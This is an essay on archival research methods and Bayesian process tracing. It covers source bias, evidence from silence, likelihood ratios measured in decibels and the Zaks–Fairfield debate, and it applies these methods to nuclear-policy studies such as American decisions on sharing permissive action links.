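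Trachtenberg is warier of what leaders say in public, unless they take a political risk by saying it. Bennett and Checkel similarly find Warren Buffett more convincing than a person of moderate income when he argues for higher taxes on the rich. They recommend discounting a source's evidence according to the source's likely motives, then using that evidence to revise the estimate of those motives. The date of release also matters. The French government was still arguing its case in 1914 when it selected and published a collection of documents on the outbreak of the war. The historian Luigi Albertini later found suppressions, alterations and falsifications in the collection.

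The political scientist Richard Neustadt said that if he had to choose between the documents and late, partial interviews with some of the main participants, he would discard the documents. Trachtenberg reports that such remarks astonish most historians, since memories fade and participants want to look good. Neustadt's preference makes some sense for decisions settled by telephone. But an interviewer who has read the papers can ask about a particular memo and can tell when the answer contradicts it.

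### Lawsuits and inquiries

Companies have no thirty-year rule, and their files may never become public. But in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which is how outsiders came to read the tobacco companies' internal papers. Such papers can be very frank, because staff wrote them for colleagues. They are a biased sample of views within the firm, however, because opposing lawyers ask for documents about the harm in dispute and quote the worst of them, while the firm can usually withhold its own lawyers' advice. If the files become thinner after a first lawsuit, the reason may be that staff were less worried about the hazard or that they avoided writing things that could be used in court.

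An official inquiry can often compel people to testify, but the officials who write its report may have interests of their own. When the Department of Agriculture reported to the Senate on the elixir deaths, it included the FDA, whose head wanted a stronger law. The department could not easily misreport what was in the bottles, since outside chemists could test them. Its view of which legal powers would have prevented the deaths deserves more suspicion.

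### What McNamara told the British

In December 1962 the United States was about to cancel Skybolt, a missile that Britain had planned to buy for its nuclear bombers. On 16 December the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senior officials in Washington about his recent talks in London with his British counterpart, Peter Thorneycroft. According to the record of the meeting, he said that the British had pressed for a categorical assurance that the United States favoured an independent British nuclear force, and that he had refused to give one.

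John Rubel, a Defense Department official, took notes of the London talks on 11 December. In his notes, Thorneycroft asks whether McNamara would say publicly that the United States was willing to do everything possible to help Britain keep its independent nuclear force. McNamara replies, "Yes, I would."

Trachtenberg compares the circumstances of the two accounts. Rubel had no obvious reason to distort the exchange, and his notes read like a real conversation. McNamara spoke five days later to an audience that included George Ball, the under secretary of state, who would have been upset to hear of such a promise. The Washington record may therefore be an accurate account of what McNamara said that day but poor evidence of what happened in London.

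The contradiction is a little weaker than it first looks. In Rubel's notes, McNamara goes on to say that the United States would have to consider Germany, France and Britain's commitments to the Common Market. He might honestly have remembered that conditional yes as less than a categorical assurance. The notes make a flat refusal hard to believe, but they don't prove that he lied. British minutes of the London talks would help, although a British official had a motive to make the promise sound firm.

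### When silence counts as evidence

A missing record counts against an explanation if the event it predicts would have left a trace, someone would have kept that trace, and the researcher has searched where it should be. Suppose the imaginary solvent company's records contain no mention of liability before the board voted to withdraw the product. This is strong evidence that liability didn't drive the decision if the company's lawyer attended every meeting and the minutes are complete, but weak evidence if the lawyer usually gave advice by telephone.

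Even a complete set of minutes can omit something important. At the Potsdam conference on 1 August 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders divided up Germany's foreign assets. Four sets of notes survive, two of them American. In three of them, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, asks for Greece or raises the question of who will get the assets there. The fourth set, the British one, doesn't mention Greece by name. Trachtenberg concludes that Bevin did bring up Greece, reasoning that Western governments prefer to make their leaders look discreet even in internal papers. A researcher with only the British notes could easily have concluded that he didn't.

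A large programme is harder to hide than a remark. Bennett and Checkel give the example of Iraq, where American forces searched for weapons of mass destruction for many months after the 2003 invasion and interviewed captured officials who would have known about them. Nearly all observers concluded that there were none, because the programmes needed to make them would have left documents and physical remains.

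A closed file limits how confident anyone can be in an explanation but, unlike an empty file, doesn't count against the explanation. Bennett and Checkel suggest predicting what closed files will contain. Checkel did this in research on how small groups in international organisations change their members' views, and minutes released later confirmed his predictions. This is a demanding test, provided the researcher publishes the predictions before the files open.

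The surviving papers are also unlikely to be a random sample. Cirone and Spirling point out in *Turning History into Data* that writers choose what to record, governments choose what to publish, and elites choose what to preserve. They warn that researchers who use whatever is easiest to obtain may not realize their evidence is skewed. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their study of atomic energy concentrates on the United States partly because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Their finding that policymaking was muddled therefore rests mostly on American evidence, and it would be a mistake to infer that Soviet policymaking was more orderly.

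### Choosing among historians

Most researchers cannot visit the archives for every case, so they rely on historians. Zaidi and Dafoe used secondary and some primary sources, and found Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* the most detailed and reliable of them. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, objected that social scientists pay almost no attention to how they choose such books. Historians of the same period disagree about the facts and work from different implicit theories. A social scientist will tend to trust the account that fits the theory under test, which makes the test partly circular. For instance, someone who believes that accidents produce laws could rely on Ballentine's account of the 1938 drug law, while a sceptic could rely on Cavers's.

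Lustick's remedy is to study the pattern of agreement and disagreement among historians instead of treating any one account as "History". Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, identify another bias, convenience sampling, alongside the tendency to favour confirming accounts. Møller (2019), in *Feet of Clay?*, offers reviewers four quick questions:

- Do the factual claims rest mainly on historians' work, not that of other social scientists?
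- Is that work reasonably recent?
- Does the author acknowledge that historians disagree?
- Does the author give page numbers?

Møller applies his questions to a 2015 article by Salter, which claimed that medieval European states resembled companies owned by shareholders. Of the six authorities Salter cited for this historical claim, only one was a general historian and one a legal historian, and he gave no page numbers. This doesn't show that Salter was wrong, and Møller intends his questions only as a warning signal.

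Møller opposes using historians as reviewers because he expects them to be too hard on generalisations and on rival schools of history. That seems too pessimistic, since an editor could ask a historian to check only the facts, not the theory. The preference for recent work also has a drawback. In *The Problem of History Revisited*, Møller observes that new historical research often gets published because it questions the accepted view. He describes how scholars saw feudalism in both ancient China and medieval Europe, rejected the idea for both, and then partly restored it for Europe. Later research may therefore revise a recent book's conclusions too.

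### The dispute between historians and political scientists

Historians have wider objections to using the past to test theories. The first is that political scientists look for a few causes that operate in many places, while historians expect a cause to depend on its context. A second objection concerns contingency. In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and initial conditions. Most historians thought this too rigid, and critics complained that it left no room for individuals to change the course of events. A third objection concerns anachronism, which means reading later ideas or outcomes into an earlier period. *Reading History Forward* describes how knowing the outcome can lead to selecting evidence one-sidedly. For example, someone who knows that the Baruch Plan failed may notice every early doubt about it and overlook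 the early support.

Trachtenberg, a historian who has worked closely with political scientists, takes these objections seriously but doesn't accept that the two fields need separate methods. He argues that historians need theory because they can learn from sources only if they bring questions to them. He also keeps the part of Hempel's view that says a good interpretation should lead to expectations about documents the historian hasn't read yet. This is close to what process tracers mean by an observable implication.

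Trachtenberg advises reducing large questions to narrow ones. In July 1914 the German chancellor telegraphed Vienna that Germany refused to let Austria drag it into a world war. Fourteen hours later Russia ordered general mobilisation. To judge whether Germany was really trying to avoid war, Trachtenberg asks what the chancellor would have done in those hours if he had meant to follow up the telegram. He finds that the chancellor took no serious action, then looks for evidence of why. This method takes account of context and allows for contingency, since the answer may depend on one man's choices.

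Trachtenberg thinks a political scientist can reach fairly solid conclusions about a major historical question in three or four months of uninterrupted work. This is plausible for the diplomacy of large states, which have published thousands of their documents in indexed volumes, but it looks optimistic for companies and closed governments. Bennett and Checkel mention that Elizabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador took fifteen years.

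### Letting others check the work

Trachtenberg's footnote for Rubel's notes cites box 19 of Neustadt's papers at the Kennedy Library in Boston and an online database. Many archival footnotes give only the box, and few readers will travel to check it. In *One Norm, Two Standards*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik recommends active citation, in which a digital citation links to an excerpt from the source and a note on how to interpret it. The Qualitative Data Repository's *A Guide to Active Citation* calls for this only where a claim is central to the argument or open to dispute. An excerpt from Rubel's notes should include the conditions that McNamara added, because his "Yes, I would" on its own makes the contradiction look stronger than it is.

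In *A Practical Introduction to Annotating for Transparent Inquiry in Qualitative Research*, O'Mahoney (2021) describes annotating an article he had already published. He found that the notes made his analysis more transparent, as well as supplying the text of his sources. But annotation takes time, and researchers may have promised confidentiality to the people they interviewed. In 2015 more than 1,100 political scientists signed a letter asking journals to delay new transparency rules, partly because of their duty to protect the people they study. Hall (2016) supports more moderate steps, such as citing exact pages and identifying sources well enough for others to find them. Excerpts are also limited because the author chooses them and can leave out a document that contradicts the argument.

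### Searching archives with language models

A researcher can use a large language model, an AI system trained on huge quantities of text, to search or label more pages than anyone could read. *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities* (Oberbichler and Petz, 2025) distinguishes biases inherent in the model from biases that arise when researchers apply it. A prompt that describes only the explanation the researcher favours could easily cause the second kind.

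The errors that matter most are the relevant pages a model misses. Suppose that 40 of an archive's 100,000 pages mention a threatened law, and a model finds 36 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other pages. The researcher has to read only about 1,036 pages and can quickly discard the false alarms. But the four missing pages may include the memo that would settle the question, and a spot check of 1,000 random unflagged pages has only about a 4 per cent chance of finding even one of them. A better check is to find some relevant pages by hand first, in varied wording, and see how many of them the model flags.

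The miss rate also affects how to interpret an empty result from such a search. If a model misses one relevant page in ten, and its misses are independent, it would almost never miss all of 40 pages about the law. An empty result is then good evidence that people didn't discuss the law often. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ever mentioned it, because the model would miss a single memo one time in ten, and probably more often if its author only hinted at the law.

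## Weighing the evidence: the four tests and Bayesian updating

Finding or failing to find a memo in an archive rarely settles whether an explanation is correct. How much the result should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely it would have been if a rival explanation were true. Process tracers often express this with four tests, whose names come from Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide for political science students. Some now also put numbers on the evidence and combine them with Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new information.

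The table applies the tests to the claim that a firm withdrew a product because its own scientists had found it dangerous.

| Test | If the researcher finds the evidence | If a proper search finds nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | Colleagues described the chairman as a cautious man |
| Hoop | The explanation survives but gains little | The explanation is in serious trouble | The firm had some data on the product's toxicity before it decided |
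| Smoking gun | Strong support | Little changes | The chairman told a friend in a private letter that the test results had made him stop sales |
| Doubly decisive | Strong support, and the rival is in serious trouble | Serious trouble, and the rival gains strong support | In a complete private recording of the board meeting, the directors give the test results as their reason |

*The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) defines passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation to be true, and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. Each test relies on a generalisation, such as "no firm acts on a safety finding without having any data". Exceptions to the generalisation weaken the test, and enough of them reduce it to a straw-in-the-wind test.

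Mahoney also shows that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, female literacy and life expectancy should be high there, and they are. Since few places in India did well on these measures at the time, Mahoney thinks passing this hoop test gives the claim real support. Failing a smoking-gun test can matter for a similar reason. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed the claim that people in Kerala eat too few calories. But severe undernutrition was comparatively rare there and common elsewhere in India, which counts quite heavily against the claim.

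### From Bayes' rule to the four tests

The numerical version begins with odds. If a researcher thinks explanation A is four times as likely as its rival B, the odds are 4 to 1, and if no third explanation is possible, A has a probability of 80 per cent. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds before the researcher sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. In symbols, with P(E | A) for the probability of finding evidence E if A is true:

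P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The probability that A is true and the evidence turns up equals both P(A) × P(E | A) and P(E) × P(A | E). Setting these equal, doing the same for B, and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the formula above. When a search finds nothing, the researcher instead uses the probabilities of not finding the evidence, 1 − P(E | A) and 1 − P(E | B).

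With suitable numbers, the formula reproduces all four tests. The last column of this table shows how someone who starts with even odds would update.

| Test | Probability of finding the evidence if A is true | Probability if B is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% if found, 40% if not |
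| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.125 | 61% if found, 11% if not |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 | 95% if found, 45% if not |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.053 | 95% if found, 5% if not |

Failing the hoop test divides the odds on A by eight, because the evidence had only a 5 per cent chance of being absent if A was true and a 40 per cent chance if B was true. The same empty search therefore strongly supports B. In Mahoney's small hoop, the evidence is unlikely to be found if the rival is true. If we lower the 0.60 in the hoop row to 0.10, passing the test multiplies the odds by 9.5 instead of 1.58.

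Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it. A press release in which the firm boasts of its concern for safety fits the claim that it acted on its own safety findings. But a firm that expected a ban and wanted some credit for acting early might be even more likely to publish one. If the probability of such a release is 0.7 under the safety explanation and 0.9 under the ban explanation, finding one slightly lowers the odds on the safety explanation.

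Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the named tests unnecessary. They argue that evidence differs by degree and that the language of passing and failing belongs to an older statistical tradition. They are right that no natural boundary separates a weak smoking gun from a strong straw in the wind. But the names still help with planning, because a researcher with one week in an archive should know whether finding nothing would be informative.

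### A withdrawn product

Suppose a firm stops selling a wood preservative in September. Explanation A is that its own tests had convinced it the product was dangerous, and explanation B is that it expected the regulator to ban the product. The regulator's first letter about the preservative arrived in June. The researcher has no reason to favour either explanation, so starts with even odds.

Before opening the files, the researcher decides to look for an internal safety memo that predates the letter. If A is true, the probability of such a memo might be 0.6, since scientists usually write down a worrying result, but these scientists might have reported it in person or found it only in July. If B is true, the probability might be 0.1, because firms sometimes record a hazard and do nothing about it. Finding the memo gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The odds become 6 to 1, and the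 probability of A rises from 0.50 to about 0.86. If a proper search finds no memo, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the probability of A falls to about 0.31.

The second figure is right only if the search would have found any memo that existed. If the firm lost some of its files, the researcher might have had only a 70 per cent chance of finding an existing memo. The probabilities of finding one would then fall to 0.42 and 0.07. Finding a memo would still multiply the odds by 6, but an empty search would lower the probability of A only to about 0.38.

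The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who gave A only a 20 per cent chance would reach 60 per cent after seeing the memo, and an enthusiast who began at 80 would reach 96. Fairfield and Charman suggest starting with equal odds, giving reasons for unequal ones, or repeating the calculation with different starting points. A researcher can also report only the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own odds. This seems best when readers are likely to disagree strongly, because it keeps the archival evidence separate from what people believed beforehand.

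A former director might also tell the researcher in an interview that the safety tests decided the matter. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this director said so" rather than taking what he said as fact. If A is true, the probability that he would say it might be 0.9. But the story flatters the firm, so the probability might still be 0.6 if B is true. The ratio is then only 1.5. Beach and Pedersen, by contrast, estimate how accurate a source is as a separate step. Fairfield and Charman object that a source's accuracy can't be judged independently of the explanations, since the director is right if A is true and is mistaken or lying if B is.

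### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that after finding the memo, the researcher finds an April letter from the company doctor, who had never seen the memo, asking the firm to move workers away from the preservative. If the letter is three times as likely under A as under B, with or without the memo, the researcher can multiply the two documents' ratios. The odds become 18 to 1, and the probability of A is about 0.95.

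In another version, the second document is a board paper that copies most of the memo. This adds little to the memo itself, because a firm with such a memo might well circulate it under either explanation. Without the memo, the board paper would be good evidence that the firm knew of the danger before the regulator wrote. If the probability of the board paper, given the memo, is 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The odds of A rise from 6 to 7.2, and its probability is about 0.88.

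A researcher who gave the copy the full ratio of 3 would claim to be 95 per cent sure when the correct figure is 88 per cent, understating the remaining doubt by more than half. The error grows quickly with more copies. Counting four copied papers at 3 each would raise the odds to 486 to 1. Counting each at 1.2, which is generous for a fourth copy, would raise them to only about 12 to 1.

In general, the researcher must estimate the probability of each new piece of evidence given both the explanation and the evidence already counted. Fairfield and Charman stress that one piece of evidence can depend logically on another even if neither caused the other. For example, an informant tells a story in December, and the researcher later finds the same story in a newspaper from May. The interview can't have influenced the newspaper, but having heard it makes the article less surprising, because the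 informant may have read the article. They also warn that no two sources are independent under every possible explanation, so researchers who follow the usual advice to consult independent sources still need to consider how those sources are connected.

In principle, the order in which researchers consider the evidence does not affect the final odds. Fairfield and Charman advise choosing the order that makes the estimates easiest, and often leaving the most decisive evidence until last. If that evidence comes first, the researcher has to estimate how likely an ordinary letter would be in a world where B is true and something almost impossible under B has already happened. They also recommend treating similar statements from similar sources as one piece of evidence.

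### Measuring evidence in decibels

Fairfield and Charman propose measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale engineers use for sound. The weight is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 is zero decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10, and a ratio of 100 is 20. The safety memo is worth 7.8 decibels, the doctor's letter 4.8 and the copied board paper 0.8.

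Weights are convenient because they can be added, whereas ratios have to be multiplied. The memo and the doctor's letter together come to 12.6 decibels. Several weak pieces of evidence can therefore equal one strong piece, as long as they are not copies of each other. The statistician I. J. Good, whose measure this is, thought that one decibel, the step from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest difference in belief that people could reliably distinguish.

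Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In sound, that is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. Many so-called smoking guns are weak by this standard. Fairfield and Charman point out that an illustration by Bennett, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, is only 6 decibels. The smoking gun in the table above is 13 decibels.

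The comparison with sound is less convincing than the arithmetic. Human hearing is roughly logarithmic, but that doesn't mean people can judge an archival document by imagining how loud it is. Historical evidence is also seldom strong enough to justify 30 decibels. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the firm would have backdated a safety memo under B, finding such a memo can't add more than 20 decibels in favour of A, however well it fits A.

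Fairfield and Charman try out the scale on Fairfield's earlier study of Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. Fairfield's explanation is that the president linked the subsidy to inequality and publicly challenged the opposition, whose candidate had been campaigning on that issue. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

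Informants in the governing coalition told Fairfield that the coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy during several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman count this as 30 decibels for Fairfield's explanation over the consensus explanation, since the party system had been the same in those years, but as only 3 decibels over the explanation about wealthy supporters. They add 10 decibels over both rivals for interviews in which a finance ministry official and the former president said the challenge had worked.

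If the three explanations started with equal odds, these two pieces of evidence would give Fairfield's a probability of about 95 per cent. The evidence favours it over the explanation about wealthy supporters by 13 decibels, but 10 of those come from interviews with people on the government's side, who have a motive to give this account because it makes them look good. Fairfield and Charman consider this motive and decide to trust the informants. A reader who thought the interviews were worth 5 decibels would end at about 86 per cent. That still clearly favours Fairfield's explanation, and the calculation shows how the result depends on how far the reader trusts the informants.

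### The dispute over Bayesian process tracing

Zaks, from whom Collier took the point that rival explanations can be compatible, became the main critic of this approach. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) examined four claims its supporters make: that the approach permits causal inference when researchers go back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, that the approach deals fully with rival explanations, and that it prevents confirmation bias and theories invented after the fact. She concluded that the method offers a useful framework for going back and forth between theory and evidence, but that it currently introduces more bias than it removes.

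Part of the dispute concerns hypotheses that are not mutually exclusive. The wood-preservative calculation assumed that either A or B was true. But the firm might have acted because of both its tests and the expected ban, neither of which would have been enough alone. Suppose we add this as explanation C, start with a third on each, and give the memo the same probability under C as under A. Finding the memo lowers B to 8 per cent but leaves A and C equally likely, at 46 per cent each. The simpler calculation put A at 86 per cent partly because it left out C.

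Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied to Zaks by distinguishing causes from hypotheses. Two causes can operate together, but "only the tests", "only the expected ban" and "both together" describe three different worlds, only one of which can be real. In a supplement, they add that Bayes' rule is a rearrangement of a basic rule of probability and holds for any propositions, mutually exclusive or not, so it does not need to be altered. This answers the logical objection. Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, accepted that the distinction was important and that her earlier work had missed it.

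Zaks thought the practical problem remained. She found three recommendations for combining two causes. One, used by Fairfield and Charman, is a five-step scale that runs from "predominantly" one cause, through an equal mixture, to "predominantly" the other. Few documents could show whether a firm acted "mostly" or "predominantly" for reasons of safety. It is also unclear how a researcher can know that the list of hypotheses is complete. Leaving the alternative as "not A" doesn't help, because the strength of the evidence depends on what the alternative is. As Fairfield and Charman explain, a suspect's glove at a crime scene is weak evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, and much stronger if the other suspect is a stranger.

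Zaks tested the method on an invented murder in Los Angeles with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. She took three hypotheses from the reply: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting. A witness saw what seemed to be Adam's car nearby. Credit card receipts put Bertrand at a distant restaurant half an hour before someone found the body. Bertrand had also left a voicemail asking the victim to drop off paperwork near the scene. Zaks started with equal odds, estimated nine probabilities, and calculated a 92 per cent probability that the two had colluded. She found this alarming because all the evidence was circumstantial and none of it connected the two men.

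Her result depends heavily on the probability she gave the voicemail if Adam acted alone and on her equal starting odds. The car and the receipts are equally likely whether Adam acted alone or the men colluded, so only the voicemail separates these hypotheses, and she made it twelve times as likely under collusion. But the victim had business in the area, so a request to bring paperwork there may not be very surprising if Adam acted alone. Raising the voicemail's probability in that case from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the probability of collusion to about 75 per cent. By starting with equal odds, she also assumes that a conspiracy is no rarer than a murder by one person. If collusion instead starts at a tenth as likely as either man acting alone, and her other numbers stay the same, its final probability is about 54 per cent.

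So the example supports her warning that a reasonable person can follow the steps and reach a very confident conclusion from poor inputs, though it doesn't show that Bayes' rule is wrong. A researcher would mislead readers by publishing the 92 per cent without showing how much it changes with the inputs.

Zaks also found some of the probabilities hard to estimate at all, such as how likely Bertrand is to be eating dim sum if Adam acted alone. Fairfield and Charman can answer this, because they recommend estimating ratios directly, and anything equally likely under both hypotheses cancels out. It is harder to say how likely the receipts are if Bertrand was the killer, since that depends on whether he planned an alibi by lending someone his card. The researcher can use probability theory to average over the possibilities, but must still guess how likely each one is.

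The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Fairfield and Charman had already cautioned in 2017 that researchers can't specify these probabilities unambiguously in qualitative work, and that numbers may hide the vagueness of words like "probably" behind false precision. They also wrote that the calculation becomes unmanageable unless the causal model is fairly simple. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They expect the calculation to add little when all the evidence points the same way or when all of it is weak. It can help when the evidence conflicts, but small changes in the numbers may then reverse the result. They see more value in using numbers to train researchers' intuition and to find where scholars disagree.

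These more modest uses seem well justified. If one historian thinks a memo is worth 10 decibels and another thinks 2, they can discuss how often firms write such memos without acting on them, and perhaps find out.

### Whether every link needs evidence

A favourable likelihood ratio doesn't show that the whole causal mechanism operated. In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's 2015 volume, the political scientist David Waldner proposed a stricter requirement, the completeness standard. The researcher draws a causal graph whose steps would together be enough to produce the outcome, then matches each step to events in the case. The researcher also needs evidence that the proposed mechanism led from each step to the next, and must credibly eliminate rival explanations.

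The safety memo shows why someone might want this. For the firm's tests to explain the withdrawal, a scientist had to report the result, the report had to reach the directors, they had to believe it, and they had to vote because of it. The memo is direct evidence only for the first step. If each step independently had a 90 per cent probability, the probability of all four would be only about 66 per cent. A researcher who found strong evidence for one step and assumed the rest could easily be overconfident.

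The standard is very demanding, however. Many political causes make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, even in combination, and few archives hold evidence on every link. The standard would also treat a study with one closed file much like a study that carelessly skipped a step. A Bayesian would reply that how much a missing link lowers confidence depends on why it is missing. Explanation A would fail a hoop test if the firm's complete board papers lacked the expected evidence, but not if those papers had been lost in a fire.

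Waldner's graph is useful even to researchers who reject his standard, because it lists the hoop tests that an explanation implies. They can then report which links have evidence, which have none because the records are missing, and which have none despite a thorough search.

### Whether analysts agree

Fairfield and Charman hold, as an ideal, that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities. There is little direct evidence on how closely trained analysts approach this ideal. Even specialists discussing a simplified example have disagreed about the starting odds. Bennett considered three explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 and gave one a prior probability of 40 per cent, after observing that all three seemed equally plausible at first glance. Fairfield and Charman reply that the prior should then have been a third, though the difference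 is small. They also report from their teaching that a day or two of intensive workshops isn't enough to learn the method, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it improves.

Small disagreements over individual documents can add up. Suppose two analysts weigh six independent documents and typically differ by 3 decibels, a factor of two, on each. If their differences go in random directions, their totals will typically differ by about 7 decibels, a factor of about five. But if one analyst is always more generous to the favoured explanation, the totals will differ by 18 decibels, a factor of 63. A consistent bias is therefore much more damaging than random disagreement, and a researcher who has spent years defending a theory can be expected to have one.

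An author can check the weights by giving the same documents to a second analyst who doesn't know which explanation the author prefers, then publishing both sets of weights. This works best for documents that outsiders can understand. In the Chilean study, Fairfield and Charman relied on background knowledge of whether particular officials were sincere, which a newcomer to the case would lack. The author would have to write down that background for the second analyst, but the author's descriptions of the officials could influence the second analyst's weights.

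### Writing predictions down first

Another safeguard is preregistration, in which the researcher deposits a dated plan with a public registry before looking at the evidence. For archival work, the researcher would state in the plan the explanations and their starting odds, list the documents to look for, and estimate how likely each document is under every explanation. The researcher would also specify which boxes someone must read before failing to find a document counts as evidence.

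Under Bayes' rule, the memo's probability under A doesn't depend on whether the researcher estimated it before or after reading the memo, just as the order of the evidence makes no difference. But people who have just read a document tend to find it less surprising than they would have beforehand. If finding the memo leads the researcher to raise its probability under A from 0.6 to 0.8 and lower it under B from 0.1 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 6 to 16. The probability of A becomes 94 per cent instead of 86, although the archive contains nothing new. Researchers can't detect this kind of hindsight by applying Bayes' rule, which is a good reason to doubt that the rule alone prevents confirmation bias.

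A written plan also makes it harder to tailor an explanation to the documents. After reading the files, anyone can construct a detailed story under which every letter was almost certain to exist. Such a story should start with low prior odds, because it is one of many equally detailed stories the researcher could have told. Fairfield and Charman allow researchers to add hypotheses during the research but require them to start again with new prior probabilities for the whole set.

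No plan can foresee every useful document, so researchers need to be free to use unexpected ones if they label them as unexpected. Preregistration is also less useful when historians have already published the main evidence, since the researcher may know what the files contain. Even with unpublished files, readers usually have to trust that the researcher hadn't already looked. Bennett and Checkel recommend making predictions about files that are still closed to everyone, which avoids this problem.

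## Testing explanations of government decisions: three nuclear studies

Few historians assign likelihood ratios to documents, but readers can still judge three studies of nuclear policy by how well their evidence distinguishes between rival explanations. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States helped some rivals but not others protect their nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe examined why governments failed to put atomic energy under international control. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), asked why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

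### Sharing safety technology with rivals

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A government may want even its enemies to have such locks, because an accident or a theft abroad could start a war. But an engineer who explains how the lock fits into a warhead may also reveal how to build a better warhead.

Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology in four cases: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. The rival explanation is that officials weighed the advantages and disadvantages of sharing each time. Ding argues that they also needed a way to carry out the transfer, which depends on how complex the device is. For a simple device, it may be enough to tell the other side that it exists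 and roughly how it works. A complex device involves practical knowledge that engineers can't easily write down, so they have to work directly with their foreign counterparts. They need established technical cooperation to do that without giving away secrets.

| Case | Technology | Cooperation between weapons scientists | Result | What a cost-benefit account could say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple early locks | Very little | Shared | Revealing the basic idea cost little |
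| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Some contacts, which officials restricted | Locks not shared | Fear of spying outweighed the benefit |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Locks not shared | The law and fear of revealing designs outweighed the benefit |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared | The danger of theft was great, and Russia had less to learn |

Either explanation can account for all four results, so the results can't be used to choose between them. The explanations imply different events inside the American government. If officials refused because the costs were too high, they should have refused before any engineer tried to explain anything. If the obstacle was a lack of cooperation, some officials should have agreed to help and then found that nobody could do it safely.

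Ding uses archives and interviews to tell the explanations apart. The interviews are important because engineers' practical knowledge rarely gets into the minutes. But scientists at the weapons laboratories often favoured cooperation, and someone who spent years building contacts abroad is likely to remember those contacts as decisive.

### Whether Washington always wanted to share

Ding's comparison works best if the American government wanted to share about equally in all four cases. If the government was less keen to help China than Russia, this could explain both the weak cooperation with Chinese weapons scientists and the decision not to share the locks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives several reasons to think it was. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and proposed much of the cooperation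 with China.

In the early 1980s, China let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason is odd because the treaty's ban on helping countries acquire nuclear weapons does not cover help to nuclear-weapon states. China is one under the treaty because it tested its first bomb in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. The officials may have been cautious, or may have had American law in mind as well, but an eager government would probably have looked harder for a solution.

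The government was more willing in 1994, though officials still disagreed. In July the State Department authorised contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories. When Hecker visited China that October, his hosts were particularly interested in working together on built-in safety and security for warheads, and he recommended this to the Department of Energy. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and six government bodies supervised it. According to Hecker, most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos then lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

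This order of events fits poorly with Ding's argument. Political reluctance came first and weakened the cooperation, whereas Ding's mechanism requires a government that was willing to act but lacked the contacts. Hecker has a motive to blame officials, since they restricted his project, and he was writing three decades later. But he also reports that the State Department approved the programme, which he might have left out if he only wanted to blame the department.

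Events outside Ding's China case show that one part of the American government wanted to share with China while another prevented it. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads, and cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. Linton Brooks, whose agency was responsible for the American laboratories, later tried to restart it. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks's colleagues in the Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

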